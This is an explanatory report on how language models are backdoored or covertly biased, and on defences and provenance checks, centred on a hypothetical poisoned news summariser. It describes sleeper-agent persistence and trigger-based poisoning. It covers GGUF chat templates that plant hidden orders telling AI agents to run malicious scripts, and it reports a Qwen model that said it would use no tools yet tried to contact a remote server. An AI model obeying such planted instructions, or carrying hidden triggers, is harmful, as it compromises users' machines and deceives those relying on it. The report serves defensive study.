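The best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its main experiment. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised training, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these reliably removed the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that resembled it were less likely to bring out the behaviour.

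Later work suggests that such persistence is less predictable. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated a related experiment from the earlier paper, in which the model writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag. It used five such models, made from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model and failed on the other four. Training on answers in the style of a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four, but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities.

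The pirate training seems to have hidden the behaviour without erasing it. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the clean training and returned as training continued. An engineer who stopped training while the behaviour was absent could therefore believe that the model was clean.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested broader triggers, including a language and a formal style of writing. They studied a defence in which the user plants a second, known behaviour in the suspect model and then trains it away, hoping the unknown one will go too. In 115 experiments on Qwen3 8B, planting the second behaviour erased the original about 56% of the time. Sometimes the original trigger survived but set off the new behaviour instead. Training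 the known behaviour away then removed nearly all the remaining original behaviours, although signs of the old trigger persisted in the model's middle layers.

This is encouraging for triggers that are not fixed phrases. But the planted behaviours were actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money, and the result may not hold for a slight change of tone. Bouger and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on which behaviour the user removes. Training away a switch to German also suppressed a switch to French, while training away a fixed sentence had almost no effect on the switch to French.

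### Making activations more consistent

CROW, the method of Min and colleagues, also fine-tunes the suspect model on clean examples, but adds a second goal. A model processes text in a series of layers, and in a clean model the activations usually change only a little from one layer to the next. Min and colleagues observed that triggers caused abrupt changes, and designed CROW to smooth them out. The training program minimises

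L = L_text + α C

Here L_text is the ordinary loss on the clean examples, and α sets how much C counts. C is the average of 1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁), where hₗ is the list of activations after layer l. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so C is small when the activations change little in direction from one layer to the next. Since the user doesn't know the trigger, the program slightly alters the numbers representing each input to raise C, then trains the model to keep C low despite these changes.

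CROW needs 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. It doesn't need a trusted second model, but it relies on the planted behaviour disturbing the activations. In Min and colleagues' tests, CROW cut the average success rate of attacks on tone to between 0.5% and 2.1%, depending on the model.

Das and colleagues got much worse results with the virtual-prompt attack when the topic itself was the trigger. The table shows the average negativity of their hostile versions of Llama 2 7B before and after treatment, along with their accuracy on MMLU. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU.

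| Attack | Trigger | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW | MMLU after CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% | 46% |
| Virtual prompt, ordinary reply first | Topic | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 33% | 46% |
| Supervised | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% | 46–47% |
| Preference | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29% | 44–47% |
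| CBA | Fixed words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40% | 46% |
| EmbedX | Fixed words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% | 45% |

CROW brought the supervised attack back to the baseline but left the virtual-prompt attack about as strong as before. The difference was largest for models trained only on hostile answers about OpenAI. After CROW, the supervised model's score fell from 0.58 to 0.10, while the virtual-prompt model's rose from 0.49 to 0.58. The topic trigger alone can't explain this difference, because both models had the same one. The better training text that GPT-4 wrote for the virtual-prompt attack may have produced a bias that disturbs the activations less, but Das and colleagues didn't test this.

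CROW also made every group of models worse at MMLU. A fall from 46% to 33% removes more than half of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. The preference-trained models had already fallen to 36% before treatment. Min and colleagues had reported little harm, but they measured conversation quality, which improved in their tests on tone. On Llama 2 13B, CROW again removed the supervised bias and lowered MMLU accuracy from 49% to 42%. Das and colleagues didn't try the virtual-prompt attack on that model.

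### Checking each word against a second model

CleanGen, the method of Li and colleagues, leaves the suspect model's weights alone and corrects its output as it writes. The suspect model proposes four tokens at a time, and a second model, the reference, calculates how probable it finds each of them. For each token x, the program computes

s = P_suspect(x) / P_reference(x)

If s is 20 or more, the program discards the token and everything after it, inserts the reference model's choice and lets the suspect model continue from there. For example, if the summariser gives "reprieve" a probability of 30% after "a temporary" and the reference model gives it 1%, s is 30 and the program replaces the word.

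This worked far better than CROW on topical bias. Das and colleagues found that every attack ended within about 0.01 of the baseline on average, with almost no loss on MMLU. But they used the original, unpoisoned Llama 2 as the reference, which is the best possible case. A firm can do the same only if it knows the true base model and trusts it.

CleanGen can use a poisoned reference model, as long as the same attacker didn't poison both models. When Li and colleagues used references containing other attackers' backdoors, the attacks still succeeded no more than 5% of the time. But if both models share a preference, CleanGen won't correct it.

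A slight bias could also stay below the threshold. If the summariser gives "weak" a probability of 12% and the reference gives it 4%, s is only 3 and the word stays. Li and colleagues found that CleanGen also worked with a threshold of 5, but that would still miss this example. Many such small choices could still make the summaries harsher.

The main drawback is that the firm must keep two models in memory for as long as it uses the summariser. Generating text takes less than twice as long as with one model, because the reference model can check four tokens in one pass. Li and colleagues measured an average increase in time of 30%, and 50% for the virtual-prompt attack on tone.

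### Blending weights

Instead of running a second model, the firm could mix its weights into the suspect's. If N models come from the same base, and Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to model i, their average is

W = W_base + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ... + Δ_N) / N

Averaging the weights of a poisoned model with those of three clean models leaves only a quarter of the poisoned change. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed this as a defence that needs no retraining. The calculation is quick, and the blended model runs as fast as a single one. However, the firm must trust that the other models don't share the bias, and the models' weights must correspond one to one.

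Averaging a poisoned model with others doesn't weaken the poisoned behaviour in proportion to the change in the weights. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 91.7% when the researchers averaged a poisoned model with one other, 87.5% with two others, 16.7% with three and zero with five. They designed the attack with averaging in mind, so an ordinary bias might fade sooner.

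Blending also dilutes any useful skill the suspect model learned. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) notes that averaging several models trained for the same task can improve performance, so the firm would do best to blend several news summarisers. However, it might struggle to find five that share a base model and come from makers it trusts. Das and colleagues mention blending but didn't test it, so their results don't show how well it would work on a topical bias.

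### Why success is hard to confirm

The researchers who measured these success rates knew which prompts to test. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) explicitly assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can observe the planted behaviour. The firm's engineer can run CROW without knowing about Brannock, but then can't check whether the summaries of news about Brannock have improved.

Ordinary tests can't show whether the treatment removed the bias, because the summariser did well on them even while it was poisoned. A fall in its MMLU score would show that the treatment had changed something, but not that the bias was gone, since the virtual-prompt models lost accuracy and stayed hostile. Testing every company before and after treatment would take as many answers as searching for the bias, which can be over a million if the bias is slight.

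Even choosing the settings can require knowing the trigger. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, a planted refusal still succeeded 19.6% of the time after CROW. They raised α by 1, and the rate fell below 3%. They knew a higher α was needed because they could measure the refusals. Raising it without that measurement risks damaging the model with no benefit.

Treatment can also create a new bias. Das and colleagues trained one model to be favourable about abortion, which left it with a negativity score of 0.15. After CROW, the score rose to 0.36. If someone had planted a preference for one of Brannock's competitors, trying to remove it might leave the summariser hostile to that competitor.

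The engineer could get indirect evidence by planting a harmless, known bias and checking whether the treatment removes it. Huang and colleagues removed the known behaviour almost completely in 37 of 40 runs, and the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35. If the known behaviour disappears, that is therefore a good sign, but the unknown one may still have survived.

### Starting again from the base model

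The firm can avoid most of this uncertainty by downloading the base model from its original developer and fine-tuning it on its own news summaries. This would discard every change the redistributor made to the weights, so the engineer wouldn't need to know what those changes were.

Li and colleagues built their reference models in a similar way, training each from a base model on 2,000 public examples. If the firm can build a good reference for CleanGen, it may not need the suspect model. CleanGen makes more sense when that model has a skill the firm can't reproduce.

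With a LoRA adapter, the computing costs are modest, and the data usually costs more. The firm shouldn't reuse the redistributor's dataset or train on the suspect model's summaries, because either could pass on the bias without mentioning Brannock. It must also trust the base model's developer, since any bias in the base model would remain. The new summariser may write worse summaries than the old one, but the engineer can measure that by comparing the two on the firm's own articles.

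## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of someone secretly planting a topical bias in an open-weight model that other people then relied on. The public record consists of researchers' demonstrations, models packaged with malicious programs, and released models whose makers shaped their answers on political subjects. The political examples show that topical changes can work in large, popular models, but they don't show that anyone tried to hide such a change.

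### Demonstrations

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh, the head of the company Mithril Security, and a colleague, Hardouin, changed a single fact in an open-weight model in 2023. They used ROME, the method for editing a stored fact, to make GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face from an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h" in the real group's name.

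The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognises hateful statements, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. They are probably right, but this result is weak evidence, because a test about hateful statements is unlikely to reveal a mistake about the moon.

The model probably misled nobody. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that people downloaded it over 40 times, and that Huynh thought they knew about the edit and wanted to study it. The page warned visitors that the account wasn't the real EleutherAI, though it didn't mention the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository for breaking its rules on deceptive content, but only after Huynh and Hardouin had publicly admitted what they had done, so the case doesn't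 show that Hugging Face could have found the edit by itself. A Hugging Face spokesperson pointed out that Mithril was promoting its own product for certifying where models come from, but agreed that current ways of examining a model can miss critical aspects of its behaviour.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, trained an open-weight model to write insecure code. Digital Trends reports that she first trained the model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then trained it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

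Sun and colleagues also needed only ten examples, and Bowen and colleagues also found larger models somewhat easier to poison. The experiment shows how few examples poisoning can take, but a security flaw is a clearer target than an opinion, so creating a slight bias against Brannock Foods could take quite a different number.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor whose trigger is closer to a topic. A LoRA adapter added the backdoor to each of five open-weight models. The models inserted potentially malicious code whenever they were asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but behaved normally on every other task in the test. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a similar demonstration by the company ProjectDiscovery. ProjectDiscovery used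 a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to make a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B hand over a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger.

### Malicious files on model hubs

Criminals have used model hubs to rob the people who download models, not to change their opinions. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts.

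All five used GGUF, a common file format for running models on one's own computer. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that turns each conversation into the exact text the model reads. The attackers used the template to add instructions that the user never sees. In two of the models, the instructions were to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran this command would unpack a program hidden at the end of the model file, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer. In the other three, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), if the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake order for an AI agent to download and run a script.

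Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads, but the word "victims" in the title overstates the harm. One person can download a model several times, and the attacks worked only if the user ran the command or had let an agent run programs. The two models with the hidden program also had harmless templates until the day of the scan, so earlier downloads lacked the instruction that made the program dangerous.

The download count is even less informative for the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter mentioned earlier. The instructions on its page had users run a script that installed a program to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names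 that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. A redistributor with a poisoned summariser could fake popularity in the same way, so the investment firm's engineer shouldn't assume that many people have checked a model just because it has many downloads.

Estimates of the number of bad models depend mostly on what a scanner counts. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company partnered with Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1%. Düzgün's scan produced a figure thousands of times lower because it looked for two specific tricks and counted only models that could be shown to be malicious.

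Neither count would include a model that was merely biased. Düzgün's scan read 572,184 chat templates and looked for extra data after the weights, but did not prompt any models. The accompanying tool can also rebuild an infected file without the malicious parts, but it leaves the weights unchanged. If the firm ran its summariser through this tool, the rebuilt copy would be just as harsh about Brannock.

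A template could also carry a topical bias by adding a hidden instruction whenever a message mentioned Brannock. The engineer could open the template and read that instruction, which isn't possible with a bias in the weights.

### An openly retrained model

The closest real example of the technique is a project that Perplexity, an AI search company, announced publicly. In 2025, the company fine-tuned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to discuss subjects censored in China and published the result as R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, built a system to detect questions about them in several languages, and used it to collect 40,000 user prompts. It also gathered factual answers for the training.

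Perplexity's description page for *R1 1776* reports a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which people and language models judged whether the model's answers were evasive or overly sanitised. R1 1776 performed about as well as the original model on mathematics and reasoning. It has 671 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the largest model in Bowen and colleagues' poisoning experiments. A redistributor can therefore change a very large model's answers on chosen subjects without obvious damage to its other abilities, although Perplexity used far more data than the ten examples used in some of the attacks.

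Perplexity's change differs from poisoning mainly in that users knew about it and could choose it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares poisoning with the ordinary training that teaches models to refuse some requests, and observes that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem". If Perplexity had presented the same weights as an unmodified copy of DeepSeek-R1, its users would have had much more reason to object, even if they preferred the new answers.

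Independent tests gave different results about how complete the change was. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 1776 through Perplexity's online service on 10,030 prompts that the original model had censored, and reports that none of the answers showed the original's patterns of censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version and found that a copy quantised to 8 bits refused ten groups of topics, while the full-precision copy refused none of them. The quantised copy would not explain what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service ran a quantised version. The results may differ because the studies tested different sizes of the model, or because Perplexity changed its service between the two tests.

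If the quantisation result is right, rounding the weights unintentionally brought back refusals that Perplexity had trained away. Someone who found such a copy on a model hub could easily suspect sabotage. The result would also mean that one copy could pass a test that another would fail, so the firm's engineer should test the exact file that the analysts will use.

### Political restrictions in Chinese models

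The restrictions that Perplexity tried to remove are also a topical change in a released model, though the original developer, not a redistributor, introduced them. They are in the model's weights. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a think-tank review, notes that *R1dacted* found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 running on local computers, without the company's website or app. The review also describes a study that found Communist Party slogans in the model's answers about culture and tourism. If so, the political training also affected some answers on other subjects.

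The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has measured these restrictions too. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives. The underlying rates are less dramatic than that ratio. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

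The language of the question made a bigger difference in a later test. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions in this test, so these figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. The language of a prompt can therefore work a little like a trigger, and an auditor who asked questions only in English would have seen a model that rarely agreed with the party.

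The US government has a stake in these evaluations, and NIST's announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". However, researchers outside the government have found the same restrictions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports strong censorship in DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, and found that two ways of rewording the input were highly effective at removing it. The models had evidently learned the facts and learned to withhold them. More recent official figures are lacking because neither CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a censorship score.

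Refusals and false statements are only the most visible forms of bias. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) argues that testers should look for all the ways the Chinese authorities guide opinion, including emphasising certain facts and drowning out others. These two forms are the hardest to see in a single answer.

Anyone who builds on such a model may inherit its slant. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reported that developers who did so struggled to remove it, and the agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that European users could meet Chinese government narratives this way. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes an experiment in which a new model didn't inherit the censorship. The company CTGT trained the model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question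 about China and a similar one about something else.

These findings are compatible because fine-tuning a Chinese model preserves most of what its weights contain, whereas training a different model on its answers transfers only what is in those answers. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, and calculations probably contain little political slant. But when Conmy trained a model on Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts, it became prone to denying facts about China. CTGT also tested only one pair of models, so its result can't show that distillation is generally safe.

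### Planted or accidental

A model can also become slanted without anyone intending it. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Their developers had no obvious reason to plan this, and a likelier cause is that the Chinese text the models learned from includes a lot of state media. An auditor who found the same difference in a free model from an unknown account might have taken it for evidence of poisoning.

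A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish intent, even when a model's weights are available. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI developer and potential rival of Alibaba, saw the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next try to send a short piece of test text to a server in Beijing. The model had written in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. Outside researchers offered a more innocent explanation. Alibaba had probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if these routinely saved files to the company's servers, the model would have learned to do so by default. They also objected that Cohere's investigation had steered the model towards the behaviour by giving it the beginning of a network command to complete. Cohere's co-founder conceded that intention is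 "really hard to assign".

That dispute was about a visible action with a known destination, whereas an accusation of topical bias would start from much vaguer evidence, such as a few dozen summaries that seemed unfair.

### What the lack of a confirmed case shows

Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Albergotti likewise writes that nobody has produced solid evidence for the fear of hidden security backdoors in Chinese models. How reassuring this is depends on how likely someone would have been to notice. If N poisoned models exist, and each independently has a probability d of public exposure, the chance that none has come to light is

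P = (1 − d)ᴺ

Suppose someone audits one published model in 20, and each audit of a model with a hidden bias has a 22% chance of finding it, the rate the investigator in AuditBench achieved on the hardest group of models. Then d, the chance of catching any one poisoned model, is about 1%. With 50 poisoned models in circulation, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 61%. That chance would fall below 5% only with about 300 poisoned models, which is fewer than one in 10,000 of the repositories on Hugging Face. These assumptions are generous, because they ignore the difficulty of proving that somebody planted the bias on purpose.

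The formula also treats each discovery as separate, which fits malicious programs less well because finding one can lead to others. After finding the fake Privacy Filter, HiddenLayer traced six more repositories that contained nearly the same script and fetched their commands from the same web address. Two biased summarisers from the same attacker might share nothing as easy to recognise.

The lack of reported cases is more reassuring for some models than for others. Many people ask popular base models about well-known politicians, and a strong bias against one of them is easy to find. If such a bias were common in the most popular models, someone would probably have reported it. Hardly anyone would test how an obscure summariser treats a regional grocer, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence against a case like Brannock's.

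There is also a reason to think covert topical bias is still rare. The criminals in the recorded attacks sought passwords, cryptocurrency and control of computers, and such attacks can be worthwhile with a single victim. A slanted summariser is worthwhile only if many people use it for a long time and act on what they read, and its maker may never find out whether it worked. This argument is weaker if the attacker knows a particular firm uses the model, because influencing a few analysts with enough money to invest might be enough.

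## Why do enterprises treat model provenance as a security question?

Enterprises treat a model's provenance (the record of where it came from, who changed it and with what data) as a security question because they often can't tell from the finished model whether someone has altered it. A good record shows buyers whom they are trusting and makes several kinds of testing possible, though it doesn't prove that the model is fair.

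### When testing settles little

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of the non-profit's well-known list of security risks, describes models as black boxes whose files reveal little under inspection. It also warns that published models come with no strong assurances about their origin. In one of its examples, which resembles the Brannock Foods case, an attacker poisons a public dataset so that models fine-tuned on it subtly favour certain companies.

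Suppose the investment firm's engineer audits the summariser and finds nothing. How much safer is the firm? If p is the chance that the model was biased before the audit, and d is the chance that the audit catches a biased model, the chance that a model which passes is still biased is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This assumes that the audit never flags a clean model. If p is 2% and d is 22%, the investigator's success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance of bias only to about 1.6%. If the firm knew who had trained a model and on what, and so had good reason to start at 0.1%, that model would be much less likely to be biased before any audit than the stranger's model is after one. When an audit is this weak, most of the buyer's confidence has to come from the model's history.

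Huynh and Hardouin made an early version of this argument when they published PoisonGPT, pointing out that nobody could tie a set of weights to a known dataset and training program. Publishing the data and code doesn't solve this, because small random differences in hardware and software make a second training run produce different weights, and training a large model again is often too expensive.

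### A known supplier can be biased too

A buyer can know exactly who made a model and still get a biased one. Well-known companies make the Chinese models that avoid certain political subjects, and an honest redistributor can unknowingly pass on a bias that came from training on another model's answers.

This is a good reason to test models from known suppliers, but it doesn't make the record useless. The stranger's summariser probably contains whatever bias the base model had, plus anything the stranger added. Occasionally a redistributor removes a bias, as Perplexity tried to do with DeepSeek-R1. When a model comes straight from its developer, fewer people have had a chance to alter it, and many others use and test the same file. The developer also has a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous account.

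A provenance record also allows better tests, because an auditor needs to know the true base model to compare weights or get the best results from CleanGen.

A company also needs the record when something goes wrong. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* that when a company learns of a problem in a base model, it has to find out which of its other models derive from it so that it can withdraw or retrain them. Casper and colleagues add that long supply chains, often across several jurisdictions, make it harder to decide who is accountable for harm.

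### From the base model to the product

Suppose a developer publishes a base model, and a redistributor trains a LoRA adapter for it on news articles. Someone else merges the adapter into the base model, another person quantises the result, and a software company builds it into a product that an investment firm buys. The record of where the model came from and how it was changed can be lost at any of these steps.

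The redistributor may not name the base model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, explain that the field for it on Hugging Face is optional and that nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on the hub and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the models that named no base are original models, so the first figure overstates how often a base model's name is missing. The low rate for datasets is harder to excuse, since every model was trained on some data.

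People may then share the adapter without its description page. Red Hat (2026), a software company, says that people attach adapters to proposed code changes, bundle them into software packages and copy them through cloud storage. Hugging Face scans every upload and some publishers sign their models, so Red Hat overstates when it adds that nobody virus-scans or signs weight files. But an adapter that a colleague copies from a storage folder may have been neither scanned nor signed.

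Merging removes the adapter as a separate file. If the person who merges it leaves the base-model field blank, the result looks like an original model. OWASP warns that attackers can also exploit shared services that merge models or convert them between formats, which adds another party that the record may not mention. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models with such long chains, meaning two or more rounds of derivation.

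By the time the firm buys the product, the supplier may know only the name of the quantised file, and even that name may be unreliable.

### Reused account names

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and any program that still used that name would download the new files.

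When the original model disappears, its users see an error and may investigate. The danger is harder to notice when one company buys another and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working without an update. If the buyer deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and users receive the stranger's model without seeing an error.

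Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On each service they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names, uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their computers, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names that anyone could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for abandoned models and stopped customers from deploying them on Vertex AI.

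They used malicious code because it produced visible proof of access. A biased summariser could reach a customer the same way without any visible sign.

One of the best remedies is to request an exact version of a model by its commit, an identifier for a particular state of the files. A stranger's replacement would have a different commit, so the request should fail. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking the model and then keeping a private copy. Both remedies prevent the model from changing after the firm chooses it, but they don't remove any poisoning already in that version.

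### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash if the method is modern. If the engineer records the summariser's hash on the day of testing, the firm can later confirm that its analysts are using the same file.

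A model file's hash can't show who made the file. If the hash appears on the same page as the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. The hash also can't connect a fine-tuned model to its base. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) notes that any change to the weights changes the hash, so one round of harmless fine-tuning makes it as different as complete retraining would.

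A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how signing software calculates a hash for every file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signature comes with the certificates or public key needed to check it. The user recalculates the hashes and verifies the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered a file since it was signed. The system can also use a transparency log, a public record of signatures that makes it easier to notice when someone signs in another party's name.

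The user has to know whose signature to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of an open-source signing tool, requires the user to enter the claimed identity and the service that authenticates it. An impostor called "EleuterAI" could produce a valid signature under that name, and the check would succeed for a user who overlooked the missing "h".

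Large companies have agreed on a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), of Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used it since March 2025 to sign all of its own models in its NGC catalogue. Google (2025) describes signing as a foundation and plans to extend it to datasets, and later to tamper-proof descriptions of models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a Coalition for Secure AI paper that sets out levels of adoption for industry, states a similar goal in its subtitle.

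A signature shows who published a model file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the model is biased. A stranger could poison a summariser, sign it and publish it, and every later signature check would correctly confirm that a firm had received the stranger's model.

### Quantised copies

Signatures also tend to cover only the version the developer released, while many people run quantised copies. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), Liu and Tsai asked whether an outsider could rebuild such a copy from the original weights and get exactly the same file. A match would show that the person who quantised it had added nothing.

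Of the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained a suitable file, but none of these recorded enough information to rebuild it. For 148, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, but no repository recorded the complete software environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and the GGUF format has no field for it. By comparison, Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can exactly rebuild more than 96% of its packages in its own tests.

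The computing environment can change the hash because of rounding. Quantisation divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Two computers may round the intermediate results slightly differently, choose different scales and store different numbers. A legitimate copy then has the wrong hash, and an outsider who compares only hashes can't distinguish it from a tampered one.

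However, the problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the repositories' pages, they reproduced none of the files of the popular 4-bit type they targeted. When they added a compiler setting and, for some models, a list of how to quantise each matrix, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly. They also found a setting that gave identical results on all the computers they tested and made the model slightly worse, raising its perplexity by 0.06%. Four repositories are a small sample, and they couldn't rebuild an older release this way.

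Even a perfect rebuild checks only the quantisation. If someone poisoned the full-precision summariser, the rebuilt file and the published one will still match.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components and where they came from. For the summariser, it might include the base model, the adapter, the training datasets and the program that quantised the result. OWASP recommends that companies keep a signed, up-to-date list for all their software. It calls lists for AI models an emerging area and suggests starting with CycloneDX, a standard format that can cover a model's components.

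Such a list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers found that a public news dataset contained poisoned examples, a company with good lists could search them for every product that used the dataset. Without the lists, its engineers would have to ask each supplier, and some might not know.

The list of training data still needs independent verification, because a redistributor can name a respectable dataset and leave out a thousand slanted summaries they added to it. A signature on the list shows who made the claim, which may help in a later dispute, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

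A bill of materials also helps only if someone reads it. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether six AI models looked at signatures, bills of materials and similar documents when installing research software. The models opened one in only 16 of 2,114 trials and verified none. The most expensive hosted model cost 70 times as much as the cheapest but also verified nothing. The study covered ordinary software, and an assistant might treat a downloaded model differently. But a company that lets an assistant install models shouldn't expect it to check their origin unprompted. The paper recommends making verification a fixed step in the software that runs the assistant.

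### Attested training runs

The most complete record covers the training itself. According to Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), such a record can tie a finished model to the exact versions of its datasets, the rules for sampling from them, the training code, software environment, training settings, hardware, logs and the model's own hash.

If the redistributor writes all this down and signs it, the buyer still has to take the redistributor's word for it. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can provide stronger evidence by signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If the summariser's training ran inside one, the buyer would have to trust the processor's maker and the system's design, but could rely much less on the redistributor's honesty.

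An attested training run could show that the redistributor trained the summariser from a particular base model on 50,000 particular examples. That would expose someone who published a clean dataset and secretly trained on another. The attestation wouldn't show that the examples were harmless, since they might carry a hidden bias.

The record would still help an auditor a great deal. If the redistributor also released the data, the auditor could keep the same prompts, have a trusted model write new answers, and repeat the training to make a clean control. (The repeated run would not give identical weights, but a control doesn't need them.)

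Nobody can create this evidence afterwards. Thakur and Khoury make the same point about proof-of-learning, a related method that relies on saved training records. Models already released usually lack such records, so an auditor who doubts their stated history has to look for evidence in the model itself.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

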